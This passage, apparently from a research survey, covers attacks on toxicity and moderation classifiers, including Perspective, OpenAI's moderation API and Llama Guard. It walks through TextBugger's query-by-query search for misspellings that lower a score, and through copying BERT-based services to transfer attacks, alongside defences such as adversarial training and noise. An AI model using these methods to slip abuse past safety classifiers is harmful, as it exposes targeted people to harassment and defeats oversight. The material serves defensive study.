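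On its website, Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using the scores to help moderators decide what to review. Yet a later Jigsaw press release presented the gaming platform FACEIT as a success story. FACEIT used toxicity scores to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human moderator, and toxic messages reportedly fell by 20%. If FACEIT counted toxic messages by their scores, any players who learned to lower their scores by misspelling insults would have contributed to the fall.

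Having human moderators make the decisions doesn't solve the problem of evasion either. Moderators who use the scores to choose what to read will probably never see an insult whose author has lowered its toxicity score to 15%.

### Did retraining stop the attacks?

By 2018 Jigsaw had updated the model. Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same nine phrases again with the same alterations, then tried a new attack that removed the spaces and added the word "love". The table gives the average score for each version, with the range in brackets.

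| Version of the nine phrases | February 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% (79–91%) | 94% (88–99%) |
| With the 2017 alterations | 14% (2–20%) | 72% (38–94%) |
| Without spaces, plus "love" | not tested | 34% (15–37%) |

The old alterations had lost much of their effect, but the protection this gave a site depended on its blocking threshold. A site that blocked comments scoring 50% or higher would have caught eight of the nine altered phrases, but with a threshold of 90% it would have caught only two. The improvement may also have been limited to these phrases, since they and their alterations had been public for more than a year and Jigsaw could have trained the model on them.

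The new attack lowered every phrase's toxicity score below 40%, the threshold under which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic. Gröndahl and colleagues had developed the attack on other classifiers, so they didn't need to learn anything about the updated model first. Later automated attacks also targeted Perspective, and a 2019 attack developed on another model worked on it too.

Jigsaw then redesigned the classifier. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees et al., 2022) describes a model that reads text as a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of looking up words or parts of words in a fixed list. A misspelled insult shares most of its bytes with the correct spelling, which helps the model recognise it. The model matched or beat the comparison models on deliberately obscured text, but Lees and colleagues called protection against such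 attacks ongoing work.

Perspective's training data included comments that websites had sent to it, unless the website had opted out of storage. Human raters labelled a selection of these comments. An attacker's attempts could therefore become training examples for the next model, much as Lowd and Meek had recommended for spam filters.

Jigsaw didn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how far the scores had moved. In February 2023, they rescored about 100,000 sentence openings that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 50% fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, though their counts give 46%. Only 232 openings went from non-toxic to toxic.

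A site that kept its threshold at 50% would therefore have started to allow about 10,000 unaltered passages. Some of these changes must have corrected earlier mistakes, but without human labels, no one can tell how many were new misses.

Researchers who study attacks need the model to stay the same. If an insult scored 80% in 2020 and an altered version scored 40% in 2023, the alteration may have had no effect, because the model itself may have changed. Jigsaw offered no way to query an old version, so nobody could repeat an earlier attack under the original conditions. Model changes affected even recent results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then less than a year old, one model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity.

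Attackers were in a better position, because they needed only the current score. An attacker with a dictionary of altered insults could run it through the public page again, discard the entries that no longer worked and look for replacements. An unannounced update would have been harder to deal with for someone who could see only whether a comment stayed up, because a sudden run of failures could have had several causes.

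The 2018 retest of nine phrases is the direct evidence that retraining hindered attackers. It shows that updates can make known alterations much less effective, but not how long a typical alteration lasted or how much work it took to replace. Measuring either would require running the same attacks against successive dated versions of the model, which outsiders could not do.

### Negation, nine years later

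The missing version numbers also make it hard to tell whether Jigsaw ever fixed how Perspective handles negation. In February 2026, Alexiou and Mertoguno reported in *Not-in-Perspective* that Perspective had rated only 0.3% of negated comments as non-toxic. But they had last visited several of their web sources in April 2022, so the tests may be almost four years older than the paper and may have used either the byte-based model or the one before it.

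The 0.3% also probably overstates the problem. Alexiou and Mertoguno took 800 comments from Jigsaw's test data and automatically inserted "not" before the words that most raised Perspective's scores. Some comments still contained insults that hadn't been negated, so a high score could be correct.

Their remedy, a program that works around the classifier, splits a sentence into parts, replaces the score s of each negated insult with 1 − s, and averages the parts' scores, weighted by length. This lowered the score of a sentence ending "you are not an idiot" from 80% to 11%. The method rated 82% of the comments in one test set and 87% in the other as non-toxic. But the tests counted non-toxic as the right answer for every comment, so a filter that allowed everything would have scored 100%.

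The method could even help attackers. "Why not admit that only an idiot cooks rice like that?" is an insult, but a program that misidentified which words the "not" applies to could treat it as a compliment. Alexiou and Mertoguno didn't test insults written to exploit their rule.

### The closure

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

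Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to check the scores in these papers by submitting the texts again.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive is of limited use for studying evasion because it has no scores for newly altered comments. Researchers could train a surrogate on the archived scores, but after the closure they couldn't check how closely it matched Perspective on new alterations. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves and the instructions it gave raters.

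They also want any replacement to have numbered versions that researchers can cite and query again. They note that OpenAI's free moderation API doesn't meet that requirement because the company can change the model behind its "latest" label. Permanent versions would make attack studies repeatable, but a website that kept using one would give attackers a fixed target. A provider could avoid this by releasing each version only after replacing it, although attackers could still practise on the old version and hope their examples transferred to the new one.

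## TextBugger: automated search for the edits that lower a score

Hosseini and colleagues identified the insults in their nine phrases and misspelled them by hand. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) automated both steps in *TEXTBUGGER*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019. Their program takes a text that a classifier blocks, uses score feedback to find the words responsible, and alters them until the classifier no longer blocks the text.

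### How the search works

Suppose a filter blocks comments that score 0.80 or higher and gives this one 0.91: "I tried this recipe on Sunday. Only an idiot or a clown would ever cook rice like that. The photos look nice."

TextBugger begins by submitting each sentence on its own. The remarks about Sunday and the photos score 0.03 and 0.02, so the program ignores them. The sentence about the rice scores 0.95. If the filter would block several sentences, TextBugger starts with the one that scores highest.

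The program then deletes each word of that sentence in turn and submits what is left. In a sentence of m words, the importance of word j is the drop in the score F when that word is missing:

Cⱼ = F(w₁, …, wₘ) − F(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ).

Deleting "idiot" lowers the sentence's score to 0.87, so that word has an importance of 0.08. Deleting "clown" lowers it to 0.90, an importance of 0.05. Deleting any of the other ten words hardly changes the score.

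TextBugger now alters the words in order of importance. It can put a space inside a word, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. It tries all five edits on "idiot", keeps the one that lowers the comment's score most, and moves on to "clown" if the filter still blocks the comment. Say the best edit to "idiot" lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.84, and the best edit to "clown" then lowers it to 0.61, which flips the verdict and ends the search.

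The search also ends if the edits have changed the meaning too much. After each edit, a language model called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the original and altered texts into two lists of numbers, p and q, and TextBugger calculates their cosine similarity, p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), which should be close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. If the similarity falls to 0.8 or lower, TextBugger stops searching for edits to that text. The check runs on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries, but it relies on a model's estimate of whether people would still understand the comment in the same way.

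The whole search takes 26 queries:

| Step | Queries | What a verdict alone would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the whole comment | 1 | The filter blocks it |
| Submit each sentence | 3 | The filter blocks only the one about the rice |
| Delete each word of that sentence in turn | 12 | Nothing useful, as the filter blocks all 12 versions |
| Try five edits on "idiot" | 5 | Nothing useful, as the filter blocks all five |
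| Try five edits on "clown" | 5 | Whether any version passes |

The last two rows assume that both words can take all five edits. Under Li and colleagues' rules, only five-letter words can, because the program inserts spaces only into words shorter than six characters and swaps letters only in words longer than four.

With label-only feedback, the program could still discard harmless sentences and recognise a success, but it could not rank the words or choose among five blocked versions of "idiot". If every word could take five edits, trying every pair of edits on each of the sentence's 66 word pairs would take 66 × 25 = 1,650 queries. A person would probably guess which two words mattered and need at most 25 queries. Even with scores, at least 19 of the 26 queries are flagged.

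Real texts take more queries than this example. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran TextBugger on hateful texts written by LLMs. The attack used an average of 194 queries per text against Perspective and 137 against OpenAI's moderation API, most of them to find the important words. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study within Perspective's free limit of one request a second. At that rate, 194 queries take a little over three minutes.

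### Toxic comments and film reviews

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on Wikipedia discussion comments that human raters labelled toxic. The last column of the table shows how many altered comments still evaded the classifier after a spell checker corrected them.

| Classifier | Success rate | Words altered | Success after spell check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 61.8% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
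| Facebook fastText | 58.2% | 5.7% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

Only three of these were ready-made moderation services. Those from IBM and Facebook were general tools for building classifiers, which Li and colleagues trained on comments from the same Wikipedia collection.

Hosseini and colleagues had lowered the scores of all nine of their phrases, but TextBugger failed on four in ten comments against Perspective. Li and colleagues apparently counted an attack as successful when the toxicity score fell below 50%.

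The search contributed a great deal. Li and colleagues also attacked three toxicity classifiers that they had trained themselves and could inspect. Altering a random 10% of the words fooled these classifiers at most 1.4% of the time, while TextBugger, which used the classifiers' internal workings to choose the words, succeeded 82.5% to 94.8% of the time. Against Perspective, an earlier automated attack called DeepWordBug succeeded 33.5% of the time.

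The paper's headline figure, a 100% success rate against Amazon's Comprehend service, comes from a test in which Comprehend classified film reviews as positive or negative. On the same reviews, TextBugger also reached 100% against Microsoft's service and between 65.7% and 97.2% against eight other classifiers. Making a program read a bad review as good could distort a film's ratings, but it doesn't get forbidden content past a moderator, so these figures don't show how well TextBugger evades moderation.

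### Do readers still see the insult?

Li and colleagues asked 297 crowdworkers to label a mixture of original and altered texts. The workers gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They noticed 30% of the errors that TextBugger had added, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts.

Li and colleagues pooled film reviews with insults, so the result is more reassuring about the reviews than about the insults. The reviews in their main collection averaged 216 words, so a reader who couldn't make out the altered words would still have plenty of clues to the writer's opinion, but an insult may depend on a single word. The workers also labelled comments only as "toxic" or "non-toxic", which doesn't show whether an altered comment was as hurtful as the original.

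Later researchers asked readers more demanding questions. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms. In one film review, it had changed a romantic "ride" to a "motorbike". People rated their agreement that TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning at an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

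Morris and colleagues then looked for automatic checks that would match people's judgement. They set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, compared with 0.8 for TextBugger, although scores for the same pair of sentences can differ between language models. They also required replacement words to be closer in meaning and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. Under these rules, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

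Most of that fall came from the rule about replacement words. Replacing whole words was TextBugger's least common edit to toxic comments, so its results probably wouldn't fall as sharply. A misspelling can make a word hard to read but is less likely to turn it into a different word.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks on reviews. The participants gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, compared with 11% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out TextBugger and other attacks that misspell words, arguing that readers easily spot misspellings and spell checkers can often reverse them.

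The importance of making a text look normal depends on its purpose. A phishing email fails if its recipient becomes suspicious, but an insult can still hurt someone who notices the disguise. For harassment, the relevant measure is the share of altered texts that people still find abusive.

### TaeBench: filtering 936,742 altered texts

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) at Amazon Web Services estimated that share for toxic text. They ran 25 versions of published attacks, including TextBugger, against three classifiers of their own and collected 936,742 altered texts. They then removed duplicates, texts with poor grammar, texts that a trained classifier labeled unnatural, and texts that no longer seemed toxic. A text passed the last check only if both an LLM and a smaller classifier labeled it toxic. Human raters examined a random sample of 200 texts at each stage.

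| Stage | Texts left | Rated toxic by people | Rated natural by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checked | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness checked | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity checked | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the texts survived, but more than two thirds of the removals were duplicates, so the removal rate doesn't measure how many attacks failed. Human raters judged that about one in nine of the original texts had lost its toxicity and one in five looked unnatural.

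The toxicity check also discarded many good examples. Human ratings before and after the check imply that roughly 104,000 of the about 137,000 texts it removed were toxic, though a sample of 200 can be off by several percentage points. The check may also have made the collection easier for other classifiers, since it kept only texts that two models could still recognise as toxic.

Zhu and colleagues tested transfer by submitting the finished texts to four moderation systems that had not been used to create them. This needs no search against the new target. The table shows the share of toxic texts that each system missed.

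| System | Wikipedia comments: original | Wikipedia comments: altered | Tweets: original | Tweets: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | not reported | 8.9% | not reported | 7.3% |

The highest success rate was 77%, against Llama Guard, an LLM that Meta built to moderate conversations with chatbots. But Llama Guard also missed 44% of the unaltered toxic Wikipedia comments, perhaps because its rules define harmful content differently from the Wikipedia labels. OpenAI's classifier missed slightly fewer altered Wikipedia comments than original ones.

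These comparisons probably understate the effect of the alterations. The attacks started only from comments that Zhu and colleagues' own classifiers had caught, which were likely the more blatant ones. A fair baseline would be each system's miss rate on those same comments before alteration.

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, which relied on GPT-3.5 in this test, missed the fewest altered texts. But it also flagged 60% of the harmless Wikipedia comments that Zhu and colleagues had altered to look toxic to a classifier. A site that used it this way might have blocked many ordinary users.

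### Adjusting the older success rates

Older success rates usually measure how often an attack changed a classifier's verdict. Multiplying such a rate by the share of successes that readers still consider abusive estimates how often the attack got abuse through. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposed a measure of this kind, the "real" attack success rate, which counts only altered texts that people think kept their meaning.

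In tests by Shen and colleagues on Perspective, TextFooler had a success rate of 96.6% and TextBugger 84.9%. But people judged only 73.3% of TextFooler's successes to be as hateful as the original, compared with 84.6% of TextBugger's. Multiplying the two rates gives 71% for TextFooler and 72% for TextBugger, so TextFooler's lead disappears. For an attack in which a language model paraphrased the whole text, the same adjustment lowers the rate from 82% to 29%. The judgements came from samples of only 30 texts per attack and classifier, so small differences between the adjusted rates mean little.

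The same adjustment lowers TextBugger's 2018 success rate against Perspective from 60.1% to 57% if 94.9% of the successes kept their toxicity, as in Li and colleagues' pooled reading test. With Shen and colleagues' figure of 84.6%, the rate falls to 51%. The older rates for attacks that replace whole words need a larger reduction, but its size can't be determined without human ratings.

The choice of starting texts can also inflate a success rate. Becker and colleagues found that 6 of the 120 texts in the HateBench experiments passed OpenAI's classifier before anyone altered them, because Shen and colleagues had selected the texts with a lower threshold than they used to judge the attacks. With a fresh sample, success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average.

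Becker and colleagues also tested OpenAI's newer moderation model, where the attacks' success rates were about 5 percentage points lower on average than against its predecessor. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words and was the least effective of the attacks, still evaded the new model 71% of the time, or 67% with the fresh sample. The researchers read ten of the texts that DeepWordBug had successfully altered and judged eight to be as hateful as the originals.

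### Spell checking and retraining

The companies whose services Li and colleagues attacked replied that they would fix the problem in the next versions. The researchers tried two possible defences.

One defense was to run Microsoft's spell checker on a comment before classifying it. This cut TextBugger's success rate against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%. The spell checker undid fewer than one in ten of the whole-word replacements, because the new words were usually spelled correctly. An attacker who knew about the spell checker could therefore use more replacements, at the risk of changing the comment's meaning. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the spell checker caused mistakes on unaltered comments, a concern Hosseini and colleagues had raised.

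The other defence was adversarial training, which means retraining a classifier on altered texts. Li and colleagues retrained their own three toxicity classifiers on 20,000 ordinary comments and 2,000 altered ones. TextBugger's success rates fell from 82.5–94.8% to 11.0–27.6%, and accuracy on ordinary comments changed by less than 3 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues tried the same defence on a larger scale with DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to detect toxicity. The table shows the model's errors on altered texts kept out of its training data.

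| Altered texts added to the training data | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| Unfiltered toxic texts | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| Filtered toxic texts (TaeBench) | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| TaeBench plus a balanced share of harmless texts | 16.3% | 53.0% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the misses, but filtering the texts first improved the result by only 2 points. With detoxify, a second classifier, training on unfiltered texts worked as well as training on filtered ones. Careful filtering therefore seems more useful for measuring attacks than for training against them. Training on altered toxic texts alone made DistilBERT more likely to classify altered harmless texts as toxic, presumably because it learned to treat the alterations as a sign of toxicity. Adding altered harmless texts to the training data corrected this.

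In both studies, as in Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters, the attacker didn't get to search again. The same 25 attack versions appear to have produced both the training and the test texts in Zhu and colleagues' study, although they describe the test attacks as unseen. DistilBERT also did unusually badly on these texts before it improved, because they had been created partly by attacking a DistilBERT model trained on the same Wikipedia data.

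Morris and colleagues retrained a film-review classifier on texts that TextFooler had altered, then ran TextFooler again on the new version and found no significant change in the attack's success rate. The task was different and the attack replaced whole words, so misspelled insults might give another result. Still, a classifier can learn to recognise thousands of altered texts and remain just as easy to fool with new ones, so there is good reason to distrust any defence tested only on old examples.

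*ContiGuard* (2026) argues that training a classifier on a fixed set of alterations can't keep up with attackers, and instead updates the classifier as new kinds of alteration appear. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) searched classifiers for the components that altered text exploits. Switching off a single attention head, one of the many small parts a language model uses to relate words to each other, recovered up to 70 percentage points of accuracy on altered texts in one classifier and up to 37 in Llama Guard 2. It lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points. This method matched or beat adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered texts, on one of their two datasets but did worse on the other.

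## Copying BERT-based services: surrogate models and transferred attacks

A search such as TextBugger's sends the classifier many queries that get flagged, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier could run the search on that copy and send only the finished text. Pearce and Landers copied Proofpoint's spam filter for this purpose but published no success rate. Other researchers have measured how closely outsiders can copy a text classifier and how often attacks prepared on a copy work on the original.

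### How extraction works

Extraction has four stages. The attacker first chooses queries, which can be any text and need no labels, then sends them to the service and records the outputs, such as 0.91 for the rice comment.

In the third stage, the attacker trains a surrogate to give the same answers. Shen and colleagues, for example, minimised the average squared difference

L = (1/n) Σ (H′(xₖ) − yₖ)²,

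where yₖ is the service's answer to text xₖ, H′(xₖ) is the surrogate's answer and n is the number of texts. If the surrogate gives the rice comment 0.71 instead of 0.91, that comment adds 0.04 to the sum, and training adjusts the surrogate to make the total smaller. Finally, the attacker measures the copy's fidelity on texts kept out of the training.

Companies use a similar procedure, distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Krishna and Papernot point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* that an extraction attacker usually lacks the original training data, can't see inside the original model and has no need for a smaller one.

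Extraction became easier after Google released BERT in 2018. BERT is a language model that learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words in a huge amount of text. A company can turn it into a classifier by adding a small output layer and training the result on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can download BERT too, and needs the service's answers only to train the copy on the company's task, because BERT already represents the language well.

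### Random words as queries

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, fine-tuned BERT for four tasks and tried to copy each model without any of its training data. They queried the models with strings of random words and with Wikipedia passages, some of which had their rarer words replaced at random. Where a task required a question about a passage, they picked words from the passage and put a word such as "what" in front.

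The table shows the results when the attacker made as many queries as there were examples in the original model's training set. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the task of finding answers in a passage, which uses F1 out of 100.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
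|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a sentence as positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |

The sentiment classifier, the closest of the four to a moderation classifier, was the easiest to copy. With a tenth of the queries (about 6,700), the copy trained on Wikipedia text still reached 89.6%, although the one trained on random words fell to 75.9%. The copy of the yes-or-no model was barely useful, since always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. Using fifty times as many queries, which cost about $516, raised its score to 72.7%.

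When the service hid its scores and returned only its top label, the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies fell by less than one percentage point on all three tasks where Krishna and colleagues tested this. Label-only feedback hinders a word-by-word search such as TextBugger's, but an attacker can use the labels to train a copy that does return scores, then run the search on the copy.

Much of the success came from BERT's general training. With the same Wikipedia queries, a question-answering network without that training reached an F1 score of only 58.9, compared with 86.1 for the BERT copy. That network reached 79.5 with real questions, so it could learn the task, but not well from nonsense questions.

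The copies matched the originals less closely on unusual inputs. The question-answering copy's agreement with the original fell from 86.6 on real questions to 59.2 on scrambled ones, even though it had learned from scrambled questions. Average agreement among five versions of the original that differed only in their random starting values similarly fell from 90.4 to 53.0. Models that give nearly the same answers to ordinary text can therefore differ widely on strange text, which often includes the misspelled or reworded comments that attackers write.

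Random words would probably be less useful for copying a moderation classifier than for copying a sentiment classifier. A sentiment classifier has to label every string positive or negative, so even nonsense produces both labels. A toxicity classifier would rate most strings of ordinary words as harmless, and a copy trained on those answers would learn to allow nearly everything. To learn what the service blocks, the attacker has to submit some abusive text, which the service is likely to flag.

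### From a copy to an attack

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues used their copies to attack the originals. The originals were four fine-tuned BERT classifiers, none of them for moderation. Two classified reviews from Trustpilot and Yelp by sentiment, and two classified news articles and blog posts by topic. The researchers queried the news classifier with articles from other publishers and the other three with Amazon reviews, so the copies were not trained on the original training texts.

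The researchers could inspect the copies' internals, so they could calculate which words most affected a copy's prediction. They put typos in those words and submitted the altered texts to the original model. The transfer rate is the share of these texts that the original misclassified. In the first five columns of figures, the number of queries equals the number of examples the original was trained on. In the last column, it is five times that number.

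| Classifier | Queries | Cost at Google's prices | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer | Transfer with 5× queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| News topics | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% | 76.5% |

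At IBM's prices, each copy would have cost three times as much. A tenth of the queries was often enough for an accurate copy. The Yelp copy still reached 92.4% accuracy, but the blog copy, with only about 710 queries, fell to 36.8%. The subject of the queries also affected accuracy, and using news articles instead of reviews lowered the blog copy's accuracy at the full budget from 88.2% to 83.1%.

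Access to the copies' internals seems to have made attacks transfer much more often. Texts from the attack that used this access transferred 36% to 65% of the time, compared with 16% to 41% for TextBugger, which used only the copies' outputs. The two attacks also make different edits, so access may not explain the whole gap.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the method would get abuse past a moderator. The blog classifier has ten topics and any wrong one counts as a success, whereas someone evading a filter needs it to label abuse as acceptable. The Trustpilot classifier already got 14.5% of unaltered reviews wrong, and the transfer rate does not subtract such errors. He and colleagues also didn't ask readers whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

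They also did not measure fidelity, the share of articles on which the copy and the original agree, but the error rates set limits on it. The original news classifier was wrong on 5.5% of articles and the copy on 9.5%. They disagreed on 15% if they never erred on the same article, and on 4% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Fidelity was therefore between 85% and 96%.

### Hiding scores and adding noise

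He et al. tried two defences. One changed the original model's reported confidence and, at its extreme, returned only a label. The other added random noise to the probabilities. The table compares the label-only defence with the heaviest noise.

| Classifier | Transfer with no defence | Transfer with labels only | Transfer with heavy noise | Original's accuracy with heavy noise | Copy's accuracy with heavy noise |
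|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 48.6% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 35.5% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| News topics | 47.5% | 33.0% | 20.0% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Blog topics | 64.9% | 51.4% | 32.8% | 62.2% | 81.8% |

Returning only labels was the better tradeoff because it cut attack transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points without reducing the original's accuracy. The copies remained almost as accurate as before. Making the answers look less confident without hiding them raised transfer for all four classifiers.

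Moderate noise lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points and attack transfer by 10 to 13 points for three classifiers, but it did not help with Trustpilot reviews. Heavy noise reduced transfer further but made the service much less accurate. Customers of the blog classifier would have received the right topic 62.2% of the time, down from 97.1%, while the attacker's copy was right 81.8% of the time.

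The transfer figures under heavy noise are hard to interpret. The noisy Trustpilot classifier apparently misclassified a smaller share of the altered reviews (28.3%) than of the ordinary ones (36.8%). The researchers may have measured transfer against the original classifier without the noise. If so, the figures measure how much the noise degraded the copy, but not how the noisy service would have handled the altered reviews.

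A copy can be more accurate than the answers it learned from because random errors largely cancel out in training. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If the service flips each verdict at random with a fixed probability below one half, the copy's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, just as it does with no defence. Because training averages out the random verdicts, the attacker doesn't have to repeat each test, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did.

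Wang and colleagues therefore proposed Misleading Shift, a defence whose errors all favour the same verdict. It finds the most common verdict among a customer's queries and moves every answer towards it. Suppose most of the queries are harmless and one comment has a 60% probability of being toxic. A shift of 1 on the logarithmic scale would lower the returned probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e), or about 36%. A copy trained on such answers classifies almost everything as harmless. In a test on a toxicity classifier, the copies' F1 scores fell close to zero, while two earlier defences that altered each answer without regard to the other queries barely hindered the attacker.

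An ordinary comment section also sends mostly harmless text, so this defence would shift its scores in the same direction, and a site using a fixed threshold would miss more abuse. The researchers compared defences at equal average damage to the answers, but did not examine how that damage would affect the scores of a site's abusive comments. The method also requires a batch of a customer's queries before answering, while a live moderation service has to answer each comment as it arrives.

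Krishna and colleagues tried to detect nonsensical queries and to watermark the answers, but an attacker who expected either measure could get around it.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attack transfers when the change that lowers the surrogate's score also lowers the target's. For inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as the pixels of a photograph, a short formula describes when that happens. Let s be the target's score and ∇s its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The attacker doesn't know ∇s and makes a small change δ against the surrogate's gradient instead. The target's score then falls by about

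‖∇s‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose a picture scores 0.91, the threshold is 0.80 and the change would lower the score by 0.20 if the attacker knew the target's own gradient. With cos θ = 0.7, the score falls by 0.14 to 0.77 and the picture passes. With cos θ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.81 and the filter blocks it.

A similar principle applies to text, although words can't change by tiny amounts. Misspelling "idiot" in the rice comment will lower both models' scores if both depend on that word, as two models trained on similar comments probably do. If the surrogate instead relies on "rice" because of a coincidence in its training data, removing "rice" will lower only the surrogate's score.

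Studies that mainly used images support this account. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that gradient similarity and the surrogate's smoothness correlated with transfer much better than the surrogate's accuracy did. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), simpler surrogates worked better on average, which fits the idea that complex models pick up more quirks of their own. The same study found that an attacker could often succeed with a small amount of similar data and no queries to the target.

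An attacker can't tell from averages like these whether a particular example will work. Experiments in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) showed that this is hard to predict, and that the outcome can change even between two surrogates that differ only in their random starting values.

For text, the clearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who varied the models used for the news classifier and its copy. BERT-large has 24 layers and BERT-base has 12. RoBERTa and XLNet are later language models of the same general kind.

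| Original built on | Copy built on | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copies' accuracy varied by little more than one percentage point, but the transfer rate of attacks built on them varied by more than 30. An attacker therefore can't tell from a copy's accuracy on ordinary articles how well its attacks will transfer.

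### A faithful copy that transfers poorly

A copy can have high fidelity and still produce attacks that transfer poorly, even when it shares the original model's design. Suppose a copy and a platform's filter give the same verdict on 900 of 1,000 comments, so fidelity is 90%. All 100 disagreements are on comments that score near the threshold.

| Comments | Number | Same verdict | Allowed by the copy | Allowed by both |
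|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Near the threshold | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Clearly abusive | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The platform allows 720 of the 800 comments that the copy allows, but attacks may transfer much less often. The attacker starts with a clearly abusive comment and changes it only until the copy allows it, so the result usually scores just below the copy's threshold. In that range, shown in the middle row, the platform allows only 20 of the 100 comments that the copy allows. If altered comments behave like ordinary ones with similar scores, the transfer rate is 20%.

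The attacker could keep changing the comment until the copy scored it far below the threshold. That would allow for larger errors in the copy, but each further change makes readers less likely to see an insult. The attacker could also improve the copy near the threshold by collecting more answers there, but this would mean more flagged queries.

### Copies of hate-speech classifiers

Shen and colleagues measured fidelity and transfer on real moderation classifiers. They copied Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and TweetHate, a public classifier trained on tweets. Their queries came from a balanced set of 7,282 hateful and harmless texts written by LLMs, with a fifth held back for testing. They ran TextFooler, the word-replacement attack, on each copy and submitted the altered texts to the classifier it copied.

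| Target | Copy built on | Fidelity | Success against the copy | Success against the target |
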